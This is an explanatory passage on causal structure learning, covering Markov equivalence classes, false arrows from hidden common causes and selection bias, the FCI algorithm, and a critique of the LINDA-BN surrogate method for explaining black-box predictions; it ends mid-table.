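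Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) review what is known about class sizes in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*. The largest class for n variables consists of the n! graphs with a link between every pair, which is 3,628,800 graphs for ten variables. In enumerations and simulations of small graphs, classes average fewer than four members, and other researchers have proved that the expected size stays below a fixed limit however many variables there are.

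The average comes from picking a graph uniformly at random, and nearly all graphs are dense. But Jahn and colleagues expect useful causal graphs to be sparse, and they prove that if each variable has only a limited number of links on average, the expected size of the class grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Under the test in their proof, an arrow can be reversed on its own without leaving the class if the variables at its two ends have the same parents, not counting the arrow itself. In the common-cause graph, Infection → Fever passes because neither variable has another parent. In the car network, Flat battery → No start fails because the empty tank is a parent of No start but not of Flat battery.

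If several reversible arrows have no variables in common, reversing one does not affect the others. Twenty such arrows give at least 2²⁰ graphs, or more than a million. Sparse random graphs tend to contain many such arrows, because many variables have a single parent with no parents of its own.

### Why a plain line does not mean even odds

People often assign probability 0.5 to each direction of an undirected edge. Kummerfeld (2021), in *A simple interpretation of undirected edges in essential graphs is wrong*, shows that this can commit someone to bets that are certain to lose money.

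If plain lines link infection to cough, fever and headache, at most one arrow can point into infection, because two would create a v-structure. The equivalence class therefore contains four graphs. In one, infection causes all three symptoms. In each of the others, one symptom causes infection, which causes the other two.

Kummerfeld offers three bets, one for each symptom. A bet pays $6 if the arrow runs from that symptom to infection and loses $4 otherwise. Someone who gives each arrow even odds of running either way expects to gain $1 on each bet and accepts all three. But at most one bet can win, so the best possible result is a loss of $2 ($6 − $4 − $4). If infection causes all three symptoms, the loss is $12.

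With only cough and fever, even odds on each arrow do not lead to a sure loss, but they give probability zero to the common cause, the explanation most doctors would consider first. Cough → Infection and Fever → Infection can't both be true, so if each has probability 0.5, one of them must be true.

Kummerfeld proposes assigning probabilities to whole graphs and calculating the probability of each arrow from them. He proves that this avoids sure losses on such bets and conjectures that no other method does. If the four graphs with three symptoms are equally likely, each arrow has probability 0.75 of pointing away from infection. Such imbalances are common. Across all graphs with four variables and three links, 46% of the plain lines have a 75% probability of pointing in one particular direction when every graph in a class is equally likely.

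The problem affects a common way of measuring confidence, which is to run a learning program on many resampled versions of the data. Suppose a plain line between X and Y appears in 60% of runs and X → Y in 40%. Counting each plain line as half an arrow in each direction gives X → Y a probability of 70%. But the correct split for each line depends on the rest of the graph in that run. Weighting whole graphs equally is also only a starting point, and a doctor who knows that infections cause coughs should not do it.

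### Settling the remaining directions

An experiment can distinguish equivalent graphs. If researchers could switch infection on and off, both symptoms would respond if infection were their common cause. If the graph were Cough → Infection → Fever, only fever would respond, and if it were Fever → Infection → Cough, only cough would. An experiment on cough would be less informative because it could only confirm or rule out the chain that starts with cough. If neither infection nor fever responded, the other two graphs would both remain possible.

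Time order can also help, since an effect does not come before its cause. If patients were infected before they developed either symptom, that order rules out both chains with an arrow into infection. The order that matters is when the events happened, not when they were recorded, because a clinic may note a cough on Monday and diagnose the infection behind it on Wednesday. Time order can also reveal a false assumption. If every graph in the class has an arrow from A to B but B happened first, Verma and Pearl suggest that a hidden common cause may be responsible.

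A third approach is to make assumptions about noise, the part of each variable that its parents do not explain. In *Consistent Bayesian causal discovery for structural equation models with equal error variances*, Chaudhuri, Ni and Bhattacharya (2025) describe two cases in which observational data are enough to recover the whole graph. In both, each variable is a linear function of its parents plus independent noise.

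In the first case, the noise does not follow a normal distribution. Let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y be X plus noise that is also 1 or −1. If we predict Y from X, the size and sign of the error do not depend on X. If we predict X from Y, the best linear prediction is Y/2, and the error is zero when Y is 2 or −2 but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. The errors are independent of the predictor only in the causal direction. With normal distributions, they would be independent in both directions, so we could not use them to tell which variable is the cause.

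In the second case, the noise has the same variance for every variable, whether or not it is normal. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y is 2X plus noise with variance 1. For the graph X → Y, the unexplained variances add up to 1 + 1 = 2. For Y → X, they add up to 5 + 0.2 = 5.2. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the true graph always has the smallest total, and that only graphs that add unnecessary arrows to it can match that total. They tested their method on a chain of three variables whose arrows could not be oriented from independences alone. As the sample grew from 1,600 to 12,800 cases, the probability that the method assigned to the true graph approached one.

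The equal-variance assumption is fragile because it depends on the units. If someone records Y in units ten times as large, the total for X → Y becomes 1.01 and the total for Y → X becomes 0.25, so the method picks the wrong direction. Researchers need a reason to believe that the noise variances are equal on the scale they used. Both methods also need numerical measurements, so a clinic that records only whether each patient has a cough, a fever and an infection would still need an experiment, a reliable time order or medical knowledge.

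## Edges produced by hidden common causes and selected samples

Suppose the clinic never records who is infected. Its data then contain only cough and fever, which have a correlation of 0.36 although neither symptom affects the other. A structure-learning program limited to these two variables can represent the correlation only by joining them with an arrow. With 1,000 patients whose records match the earlier table, the arrow raises the BIC by 63 points. About 25 patients would be enough for the arrow to raise the score.

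The network Cough → Fever describes the two columns correctly, but a causal reading implies that suppressing a cough lowers the probability of fever by 0.36.

Data from more patients would not reveal the mistake. Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that a larger sample improves our knowledge of the joint distribution but cannot separate explanations that produce the same distribution. A direct effect and a hidden common cause can each produce any joint distribution of two variables. Methods that orient arrows using assumptions about noise don't automatically avoid this problem, because their standard versions also assume that there are no hidden common causes.

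### False v-structures

The direction of an arrow is arbitrary when a network has only two variables, which might make a careful reader suspicious. In larger networks, a hidden common cause can produce a false arrow whose direction the data seem to determine.

Suppose the clinic also records recent vaccination, which sometimes causes a fever but is unrelated to coughs. The true graph is Vaccination → Fever ← Infection → Cough, with infection missing from the data. Vaccination and cough are independent, but they become dependent among patients with a fever, because a fever that vaccination explains is weaker evidence of infection. A v-structure produces this same pattern, so Verma and Pearl's procedure returns Vaccination → Fever ← Cough. No other directed acyclic graph on these three variables implies the same independences, so the arrow from cough to fever appears as well supported as observational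 data can make it.

*Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2012) describes a structure in which both arrows of the v-structure are false. As a medical illustration, suppose infection causes cough and fever, heatstroke causes fever and dizziness, and the clinic records only the three symptoms. Cough and dizziness are then independent, and each is correlated with fever. A standard algorithm would return Cough → Fever ← Dizziness, although no symptom causes any other.

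### How strong the hidden cause has to be

*How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova, 2026) shows when a hidden common cause produces a false arrow and how this affects the rest of the network. The paper covers Bayesian structure learning, which assigns a probability to every possible graph instead of choosing one. An arrow's probability is the total probability of the graphs that contain it. In the paper's models, each variable is a linear function of its parents plus normally distributed noise, and one hidden variable influences exactly two measured variables that have no arrow between them.

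Let ρ be the correlation between those two variables that remains after accounting for the known parents of the variable that would receive the arrow. In a large sample of N cases, adding the arrow improves the score if

N × log(1 / (1 − ρ²)) > log N

The left side is twice the improvement in the log-likelihood, and the right side is twice the BIC penalty for one extra parameter. Their score behaves like BIC in large samples, although it is a different score. Solving for ρ gives a threshold of roughly √(log N / N).

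| Number of cases | Correlation needed for a false arrow |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 |

A hidden cause that produces a correlation of 0.1 is therefore too weak to favour a false arrow in 100 cases but easily strong enough in 5,000. Ghosh and colleagues call this paradoxical, but the score is working as designed, because the correlation is real and a larger sample makes any real dependence easier to detect. The arrow is wrong only when read as a causal effect, and more data makes such an arrow more likely to appear.

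The arrow could point either way, but the score tends to be higher when it points into the variable whose known parents explain more of its variance. Accounting for those parents removes variation unrelated to the hidden cause, so the remaining correlation is stronger.

For example, suppose the hidden cause and the noise each contribute a variance of 1 to both variables, and the second variable also has known parents that contribute a variance of 2. For an arrow into the second variable, the relevant correlation is 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5. For the reverse arrow, the program doesn't account for those parents, and the correlation is 1 / √(4 × 2), or about 0.35. With 100 cases, the graph with the arrow into the second variable is roughly 2,000 times as probable as the graph with the reverse arrow. In the vaccination example, fever has a known parent and cough does not, so the false arrow likewise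 points at fever.

### Silent and noisy failures

A false arrow can also change the probability the program assigns to the true ones. This can happen in the car network if the owner's carelessness causes the faults but isn't recorded in the data.

Suppose the data cover only the battery, the tank and whether the car starts. If the faults were independent, the v-structure Flat battery → No start ← Empty tank would determine the direction of both arrows. But carelessness makes the faults correlated, so the program links them, which removes the v-structure because a v-structure's parents cannot be linked. All six graphs with three links fit the data equally well. Only three of them contain the arrow from Flat battery to No start, so its probability falls from nearly 1 to 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues call this a noisy failure because the program's low confidence is visible.

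Suppose the data also record cold nights, which drain batteries. Without the careless owner, the data would determine the direction of both arrows into the failure to start, but not the direction of the link between cold nights and the battery. With the careless owner, the program adds the false arrow Empty tank → Flat battery. This creates a new v-structure, Cold night → Flat battery ← Empty tank, and only one graph now fits. The program assigns high confidence to every arrow in it, including the false one, and its confidence that cold nights affect batteries also rises. A reader would conclude that filling the tank protects the battery, and nothing in the output would signal the error.

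Whether a failure is silent or noisy depends on the two variables that share the hidden cause and their immediate neighbours. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish four cases, according to whether this part of the true graph contains v-structures and how the false arrow affects their number. They generated random graphs with five variables, few enough to calculate the probability of every graph exactly, so an incomplete search could not have caused the errors. For each case they took 20 combinations of a graph and a pair of variables, and simulated ten datasets of 5,000 observations for each combination, making 200 datasets per case. The table gives average probabilities, first without the hidden cause and then with it.

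| V-structures near the two variables | Failure | True arrows | False arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, and the false arrow can keep or increase their number | Silent | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.02 → 0.83 |
| Present, and the false arrow reduces their number in either direction | Noisy | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.08 → 0.61 |
| Absent, and the false arrow can create one | Silent | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.89 |
| Absent, and the false arrow cannot create one | Noisy | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.03 → 0.69 |

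In the first row, the false arrow is almost as probable as the true ones, so a reader can't tell from the output which arrow is false. In the third row, the hidden cause also raises the probability the program assigns to the true arrows. The last column gives the probability of the false arrow in its more probable direction only. In the noisy cases, much of the remaining probability presumably belongs to the reverse arrow, not to graphs that leave the two variables unconnected.

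Ghosh and colleagues describe noisy failures as "self-announcing", but their results support this only for the second row. In the last row, confidence in the true arrows is low with or without the hidden cause, so an analyst can't infer from a low figure that anything is missing. Even in the second row, the analyst has nothing to compare the low confidence with, because they never see the figures without the hidden cause.

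They also followed one silent case as the hidden cause grew stronger. Uncertainty about the graph rose and peaked near the threshold, where graphs with and without the false arrow explained the data about equally well. Beyond the threshold, uncertainty fell as the program settled on the wrong graph. With more cases, the same pattern occurred at a weaker hidden influence.

These results cover linear models with normal noise and a single hidden cause of two variables. Ghosh and colleagues leave to future work yes-or-no data, several interacting hidden causes, and large networks, where programs can only approximate the probabilities. The mechanism is probably more general, since the clinic's yes-or-no data also produce a false arrow and the argument about v-structures doesn't depend on the type of variable.

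### Samples that depend on an effect

Sample selection can produce a false arrow even when no common cause is missing. In the records of a garage that sees only cars that did not start, flat batteries and empty tanks have a correlation of about −0.44 because of explaining away. With 1,000 such records, adding an arrow between the two faults raises the BIC by about 100 points.

A program could find the v-structure if the data included both cars that started and cars that did not. The garage's records include only cars that did not start, so the program cannot compare the two groups. This is selection bias, in which the way cases are selected creates or distorts an association.

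Hospitals select patients in a similar way. In 1946 the statistician Joseph Berkson argued that two diseases could be associated among hospital patients but not in the population, because each makes admission more likely. More than 30 years later, Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues looked for the effect in household survey data in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*. Interviewers had asked random samples of the population about their diseases and recent hospital stays, so the researchers could compare everyone surveyed with those who had been in hospital in the previous six months. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979) includes some of the figures.

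| | Movement disease among people with respiratory disease | Movement disease among everyone else | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,784 people | 17 of 224 (7.6%) | 184 of 2,560 (7.2%) | 1.06 |
| The 257 recently in hospital | 5 of 20 (25%) | 18 of 237 (7.6%) | 4.06 |

"Movement disease" here means a disease of the bones or organs of movement. The relative odds are the odds of movement disease among people with respiratory disease, divided by the odds among people without respiratory disease. A value of 1 means no association.

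The admission rates account for the difference. Of the people with both diseases, 29% had been in hospital, compared with 7% of those with only respiratory disease, 10% of those with only a movement disease and 9% of those with neither. Since 0.29 × 0.09 is greater than 0.07 × 0.10, hospital admission meets the condition under which one cause makes another more likely, so the bias is in the opposite direction to the bias in the garage example.

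The hospital figure is based on five patients with both diseases, and its rough 95% interval is 1.3 to 12. Sackett's second example, on fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, is even weaker because only one hospital patient had both. The relative odds are 1.89 in the population and 0.37 among recent hospital patients, but the interval for the hospital figure is about 0.05 to 2.8, so chance could explain the apparent reversal.

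The same problem arose on a larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) examined UK Biobank, a health study with 486,967 participants, of whom 1,410 had data on COVID-19 tests. They found that 811 of 2,556 characteristics, including frailty, medication, air pollution and ancestry, were associated with having been tested. If infection was also related to being tested, any of these characteristics could be associated with infection among the people tested even if it had no effect on infection.

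Griffith and colleagues also describe research that used a symptom-tracking app to study ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug. Users who took the drugs were twice as likely to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19. In an earlier, smaller version of the data, the odds ratio was above four, while among users who had been tested for the virus, the association was slightly negative. Griffith and colleagues say the simplest explanation for such large changes is that each set of users was selected differently.

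Analysts can sometimes correct for selection by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that are under-represented in the sample. This requires data on cases outside the sample and a correct model of how cases entered it. The garage cannot make this correction from its own records, because they contain no cars that started.

### Experiments on a selected sample

Intervening on one of two variables removes an association that comes only from a hidden common cause. It may not remove an association that comes from selection, even if the experimenter assigns the values at random. That depends on whether the selection happens before or after the intervention.

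In the earlier example, a mechanic filled the tanks of cars that had already failed to start, and the share with flat batteries stayed at 47%. Suppose someone instead fills every tank in town the night before, and the garage again gets only the cars that don't start. Of those, 67% have flat batteries. If someone empties every tank instead, 23% do. The share changes because the intervention affects which cars reach the garage, even though it doesn't affect any of the batteries.

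An experimenter can detect this selection by comparing the sample with what they assigned. If a coin flip decides which cars have their tanks emptied, half of all cars have an empty tank, but 78% of the cars that reach the garage do. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) presents an algorithm for experiments with hidden causes and selection after treatment. It compares the algorithm with six existing methods in simulations and reports that those methods may infer false relations from such data.

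### Two-headed arrows

Some methods for observational data allow for hidden common causes and selected samples. They need a richer kind of graph than a directed acyclic graph on the measured variables, because a hidden common cause can create a pattern of independences that no such graph matches.

Suppose the clinic records vaccination, fever, cough and smoking, and the true graph is

Vaccination → Fever ← Infection → Cough ← Smoking

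with infection missing. Vaccination is independent of cough, so there must be a v-structure at fever, and the link between fever and cough needs an arrowhead at fever. Smoking is independent of fever, so there must also be a v-structure at cough, and the same link needs an arrowhead at cough. An ordinary arrow has only one head. Colombo and colleagues use a graph of this form to show why a new type of graph is necessary. In an ancestral graph, the link can be a two-headed arrow, Fever ↔ Cough.

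An arrowhead at one end of a link means that the variable there does not cause the variable at the other end. A tail means that the variable there causes the other, directly or indirectly, or influences which cases enter the data. A circle means that the independences do not determine whether the mark is an arrowhead or a tail.

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B or influences selection, and B does not cause A |
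| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they have a hidden common cause |
| A — B | Both influence selection |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A, but A may or may not cause B |
| A o–o B | Undecided at both ends |

An ordinary arrow from A to B in such a graph can establish that A affects B, but it doesn't rule out a hidden common cause. Part of the association between them may still come from confounding.

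Every causal graph with hidden and selection variables corresponds to exactly one maximal ancestral graph on the measured variables. "Maximal" means that every missing link represents an independence. Infinitely many causal graphs correspond to the same maximal ancestral graph, because there is no limit on how many variables may be hidden. A program therefore doesn't need to assume a number of hidden causes.

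### The FCI algorithm

The best-known program of this kind is FCI, short for Fast Causal Inference, which Peter Spirtes and colleagues introduced in 1995. It still assumes the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, but not that the data include every common cause. Its main steps are:

1. Find the links and v-structures much as Verma and Pearl's procedure does, but leave a circle at every end of a link that is not at the centre of a v-structure.
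2. Test the remaining links again with a wider choice of known variables, since hidden causes can make it necessary to look beyond the neighbours of the two variables. Then find the v-structures again.
3. Replace a circle with an arrowhead or a tail wherever all graphs with the same independences agree.

The result is a partial ancestral graph, which represents an equivalence class of maximal ancestral graphs. The next table shows what FCI would return for the examples above if all its independence tests were correct.

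| Measured variables | Program that assumes no hidden causes or selection | FCI |
|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | An arrow in an arbitrary direction | Cough o–o Fever |
| The two faults, in cars that did not start | An arrow in an arbitrary direction | Flat battery o–o Empty tank |
| Vaccination, fever and cough | Vaccination → Fever ← Cough | Vaccination o→ Fever ←o Cough |
| Vaccination, fever, cough and smoking | No graph matches all the independences | Vaccination o→ Fever ↔ Cough ←o Smoking |

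With only two variables, FCI cannot distinguish between a causal effect, a hidden common cause, and selection. Adding vaccination to the data rules out an effect of fever on cough, and adding smoking rules out an effect of cough on fever. The clinic can then conclude, without measuring infection, that suppressing coughs would not prevent fevers.

FCI also does better in the case where a false arrow appeared without warning. When the data include cold nights, both faults and the failure to start, it returns Cold night o→ Flat battery ←o Empty tank, and correctly keeps ordinary arrows from each fault to the failure to start. The false arrow between the faults now has a circle at the empty tank, which leaves open whether the tank affects the battery or the two share a hidden cause. An analyst who knows how cars work can settle that, and programs that implement FCI let users forbid or require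 particular marks.

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) warns that FCI's worst-case complexity grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, so even moderately large graphs can require a lot of computation. Colombo and colleagues developed a faster version, RFCI, which performs fewer tests and conditions on smaller sets of variables. RFCI's graph may contain less information, but they prove that the causal information in it is correct in the limit of unlimited data. In their simulations, the two algorithms made similar numbers of errors.

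With small samples, such algorithms also tend to draw too many two-headed arrows. A two-headed arrow means that neither variable affects the other, so these errors can hide real effects. Kitson and colleagues describe a hybrid algorithm called GFCI that begins with a score-based search and then uses independence tests to remove links and orient the rest. In simulations with 100 and 1,000 variables, of which 5% or 20% were hidden, GFCI missed more of the true two-headed arrows than FCI and its variants, but the ones it drew were much more likely to be right.

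### Which structures can be told apart

FCI uses only independences, but data contain other clues about hidden causes. Suppose three symptoms each occur in half of patients and always occur together. A single hidden cause could explain this, but three independent hidden causes, each shared by a different pair of symptoms, could not. For the first and second symptoms always to agree, their shared cause would have to determine both completely. For the first and third to agree, a different cause would also have to determine the first symptom completely. Two independent causes can't each completely determine the same symptom unless it never varies, and this one occurs in only half of patients.

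Neither structure implies any independence among the three symptoms, so a method that tests only for independence cannot distinguish the two. An inequality that limits how strongly the symptoms can be associated does distinguish them.

Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2025), in *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables*, studied how often such clues matter. They assumed that the order of the measured variables is known, so later variables cannot affect earlier ones, and grouped structures that can produce exactly the same observational distributions.

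| Measured variables | Classes of structures | Classes that independences can single out |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 15 | 10 |
| Four | Not fully known | Fewer than 10% |

Structures with two variables fall into two classes, those with no connection and all the others. So even if the clinic knew that coughs always came before fevers, it could not tell from those two columns whether coughs caused fevers. With four variables, at least 85% of the classes involve inequalities. A program that ignores them loses much of the information that could separate the classes, but finding all the inequalities for a given structure is very difficult.

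In *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection*, Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues (2025) ask what experiments could reveal when both hidden common causes and selection may be present. They allow the experimenter to record each variable's natural value before setting it, as when researchers in a drug trial ask patients whether they would choose the drug, then assign treatment regardless of the answer. They define a new type of graph that keeps information ancestral graphs lose, and prove that two structures have the same such graph exactly when no experiment of this kind can tell them apart. The proof uses the fact that if researchers intervene on all but one of a group of variables, a dependence from a hidden common cause disappears, while one from selection can persist.

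Two structures are distinguishable in this sense if one could produce some set of results that the other could not. A particular experiment may still give results that fit both. For purely observational data, Carey and colleagues give several rules for showing that two structures are equivalent, but no complete set of rules exists yet. Even without selection, nobody knows whether observational data could distinguish certain structures with four measured variables from each other.

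## Networks learned to explain a black-box prediction

Structure-learning programs can also run on data about a predictive model instead of data about patients or cars. A neural network that predicts diabetes from a patient's measurements may be a black box, meaning that nobody can follow its calculations. To explain one of its predictions, an analyst can change the inputs, record the outputs and learn a Bayesian network from the results. This surrogate network is meant to be easier to read than the original model.

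The analyst has two advantages over the clinic and the garage. They choose the inputs, so if they draw every input at random and keep every case, neither a hidden common cause nor selection can link an input to the output. They also already know that the model computes its output from its inputs, so an arrow from the output to an input can't be causal.

### How LINDA-BN builds its network

Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, introduced an early method of this kind called LINDA-BN, short for Local Interpretation-Driven Abstract Bayesian Network. "Local" means that it explains one prediction at a time. With its default settings, it works as follows:

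1. Take one patient's record, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1.
2. Make 300 altered copies. In each copy, draw every feature uniformly from the range between 0.1 below and 0.1 above its original value.
3. Run the black box on each copy and record the class it predicts, such as "diabetes" or "no diabetes".
4. Cut each feature into four bins at its quartiles, so that about a quarter of the copies fall into each bin.
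5. Learn a network over the features and the predicted class by hill climbing, with BIC as the score.
6. Calculate the probability of each class in the network. If the network has at most ten variables, show all of it. Otherwise, show only the class and its Markov blanket.

The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. *Introduction to Graphical Modelling* (2010) explains that once these are known, the variable is independent of everything else in the network. In the student network, the blanket of Intelligence contains Grade, SAT score and, because of explaining away, Difficulty.

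Moreira and colleagues write that the value of any feature outside the blanket is "completely irrelevant to the classification", but this is true only when the whole blanket is known. For example, the recommendation letter is outside the blanket of Intelligence, but a strong letter is still evidence of intelligence to someone who hasn't seen the grade.

Markov equivalent graphs have the same links and the same v-structures, so they give each variable the same Markov blanket, even though some arrows may point in different directions. A reader can therefore use the blanket without trusting the direction of any arrow.

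### How LINDA-BN interprets the shapes

LINDA-BN is designed to show whether a patient is close to the model's decision boundary, which separates inputs that receive different predictions. Nearly all the altered copies should receive the same class if the patient is far from the boundary, whereas a patient close to it should have copies in both classes.

Moreira and colleagues also interpret the shape of the network. When the features directly influence the prediction, they interpret the class as a common effect of the features, and they treat this shape, together with a class probability near one, as a sign that the prediction is trustworthy. If the class is instead a common cause of the features, as in a naive Bayes classifier, they suggest that the patient may be very close to the boundary. They base four rules on these interpretations.

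| Rule | Pattern in the surrogate network | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. High confidence | The class is a common effect, and the predicted class has a probability near 1 | Trust the prediction |
| 2. Unreliable | The class is independent of every feature | Treat the prediction as wrong |
| 3. Contrast | The more probable class is not the one that the black box predicted | Inspect the features |
| 4. Uncertain | The predicted class is the more probable one, but its probability is well below 1 | Inspect the features |

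Moreira and colleagues rightly warn that a common-cause structure does not imply causal effects, and they describe its independences correctly. But they reverse the rule for the v-structure. They write that its features become conditionally independent "if and only if one has knowledge about the class variable", but knowing the class variable usually makes them dependent.

Rule 2 also conflicts with the idea behind the method. Suppose a patient is so far from the boundary that all 300 copies receive the same class. The class never varies, so it is independent of every feature in the data, and no arrow between the class and a feature can raise the score. Rule 2 would label this prediction unreliable, although it is the most stable result possible. No cases fall under rule 2 in the published results at the default range, so the program presumably placed such patients under rule 1.

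### Results on diabetes and breast cancer

Moreira and colleagues trained one neural network on a standard diabetes dataset (73.8% accuracy) and another on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features (98.4% accuracy). They then sorted each prediction by rule and by whether it was right. The next table gives the results for the diabetes test set, where a positive is a prediction of diabetes. Each column adds up to 100%.

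| Rule | True positives | True negatives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High confidence | 76% | 96% | 57% | 86% |
| 2. Unreliable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Contrast | 18% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| 4. Uncertain | 6% | 4% | 29% | 14% |

The high-confidence rule (rule 1) covered most of the correct predictions, but also 57% of the false positives and 86% of the false negatives. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that many errors fell under this rule and that the network gave little insight into them. They also conclude that contrast effects mostly coincide with errors, but on this test set the contrast rule was slightly more common among true positives than among false positives.

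The error columns probably cover very few patients, since all their percentages are close to multiples of one seventh. The training set is larger, and its published percentages fit 157 true positives, 127 true negatives, 59 false positives and 31 false negatives. Based on those counts, 76% of all predictions were correct, compared with 79% under rule 1, 63% under rule 3 and 58% under rule 4. A warning from rule 3 or 4 is therefore somewhat informative, but most predictions with such a warning are still correct, and 68 of the 90 errors have no warning.

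The breast cancer model made too few mistakes for a good test. Moreira and colleagues state that all its correct predictions fell under rule 1, but in their table the share is 83% to 88% for true negatives. Every false positive also fell under rule 1.

The rules miss so many errors because they measure whether similar inputs receive the same prediction, not whether the prediction is right. A model can make the same wrong prediction for a patient and all 300 copies.

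The result also depends on how much the copies may differ from the original. With a very small range, 92% of the diabetes patients fell under rule 1. When each feature could vary by half its scale in either direction, almost 90% of the explanations were no longer confident. Moreira and colleagues chose a range of 0.1 as a compromise between giving confident explanations and flagging possible errors.

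### Which shape the score prefers

The calculation below uses the paper's scoring formula, with the default settings, to check how the shape relates to the boundary. Moreira and colleagues do not report this result.

Suppose two features matter, each with four bins, and the class has two values. If the class is a common effect, each feature needs 3 free parameters and the class needs one for each of the 16 combinations of bins, for a total of 22. If the class is a common cause, the class needs 1 parameter and each feature needs 3 for each class value, for a total of 13. With 300 copies, BIC subtracts ½ log 300, or about 2.85, for each parameter, so the nine extra parameters of the common effect add 25.7 points to its penalty.

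The common effect can earn this back by fitting better. Because the program draws the features independently, the improvement in the log-likelihood is 300 times the conditional mutual information of the features given the class:

I(X; Y | C) = the average of log [P(X, Y | C) / (P(X | C) P(Y | C))]

Conditional mutual information measures how much information one feature provides about the other once the class is known. It is zero if the features are independent given the class, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. The common-effect structure is selected only if this quantity exceeds 25.7 / 300, or about 0.086 nats.

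In one example, the copies are spread evenly over a 4 by 4 grid, with one feature on each axis. The boundary cuts off some cells in a corner, and the black box gives those cells the other class. The fewer cells the boundary cuts off, the further the patient is from it.

| Cells cut off | Copies in the main class | Information shared given the class | Shape with the higher score | Lead in points |
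|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62.5% | 0.247 nats | Common effect | 48.5 |
| 3 | 81.3% | 0.145 nats | Common effect | 17.9 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 0.078 nats | Common cause | 2.4 |
| 1 | 93.8% | 0.047 nats | Common cause | 11.5 |

The common effect does better near the boundary, where the prediction is uncertain, and the common cause does better far from it, where the prediction is nearly certain. This is the opposite of the paper's reading.

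The result holds whatever the shape of the boundary, because the shared information can never exceed the uncertainty about the class. If five or fewer of the 300 copies receive the other class, that uncertainty is at most 0.085 nats, which is too little for the common effect to score higher than the common cause. Rule 1 requires both a common effect and near certainty, a combination the score tends to rule out.

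The common-effect structure needs even more parameters as features are added, because each new parent multiplies the number of rows in the class's table by four. A perfect fit can raise the log-likelihood by at most 300 × log 2, or 208 points, over a network with no arrows into the class.

| Features pointing at the class | Extra free parameters | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 15 | 42.8 |
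| 3 | 63 | 179.7 |
| 4 | 255 | 727.2 |
| 6 | 4,095 | 11,678 |

At most three features with four bins each can therefore have arrows into the class. Moreira and colleagues show a breast cancer example with six such arrows and full confidence in the diagnosis. Their formula could not have selected that network if each feature had four bins and the class varied among the copies. If the class was the same in every copy, the copies contained no information about which features matter, so the six arrows could not have come from the model's behaviour.

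### When the settings determine the shape

When the boundary cuts off one corner, the common-cause structure scores higher with 300 copies, but the common-effect structure scores 16 points higher with 1,000 copies of the same patient and the same model. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, while the improvement in fit grows in proportion to the number of copies. With enough copies, the common-effect structure therefore always scores higher if the prediction depends on both features. This is the correct structure, because the features cause the prediction.

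The common cause and the chain have equal scores, so if the program breaks ties by column order, as in the Asia example, that order also determines which one it picks.

| Position of the class column | One cell cut off | Six cells cut off |
|---|---|---|
| First | Common cause | Class → both features, plus an arrow between the features |
| Last | Chain | Common effect |

With the class column first and six cells cut off, the program never reaches the common-effect graph, although it has the highest score. The program starts with arrows out of the class and then needs another arrow between the features to account for their dependence given the class. A reader might conclude that one feature affects the other, even though the program sampled them independently.

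These differences matter if someone reads the arrows causally. In the one-cell example, moving the first feature into its lowest bin raises the probability of the rarer class from 1/16 to 1/4. Under a causal reading, the common-cause network implies that this probability stays at 1/16, because no arrow runs from the feature to the class. The common-cause network also describes the black box less accurately. When both features are in their lowest bins, the black box always predicts the rarer class, but the network gives that class a probability of only 0.625.

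One remedy is to forbid arrows that can't be causal. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) describes a surrogate method for graph neural networks, which make predictions from data about connected items, such as people in a social network. The method also learns a Bayesian network with BIC, but an optional "no-child" constraint prevents arrows out of the prediction. Vu and Thai introduce the constraint partly because two parents of the same child can be informative about each other without a link between them. This makes an explanation ambiguous when the prediction is one of those parents. With the constraint, the program would choose the common effect in the one-cell example.

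The no-child constraint does not make every remaining arrow causal. When PGM-Explainer explains the prediction for one item, the variable for each other item records both whether the program altered its features and whether the black box's prediction for it changed. The black box computes the predictions for neighbouring items from some of the same inputs, so those inputs are common causes of the predictions. In one of Vu and Thai's examples, information about item A raises the probability of the predicted class for item E from 47.2% to 65.8%, and part of that increase could come from shared inputs.

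### Testing LINDA-BN against transparent models

Explanations of a black box are hard to check because nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Through the looking glass*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and two colleagues (2023), who had all worked on LINDA-BN, avoided this problem by explaining models whose workings are visible. They trained a decision tree, a logistic regression and a naive Bayes classifier on each of seven datasets, making 21 models, and compared each feature's importance in the model with its importance in the explanation.

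LINDA-BN doesn't rank features, so Velmurugan and colleagues derived a ranking. They calculated how much the network's probability for the predicted class changed when they supplied each feature's value, and averaged the result over five networks. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with a correlation that is 1 if they match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | How it explains a prediction | Lowest and highest average correlation across the 21 models |
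|---|---|---|
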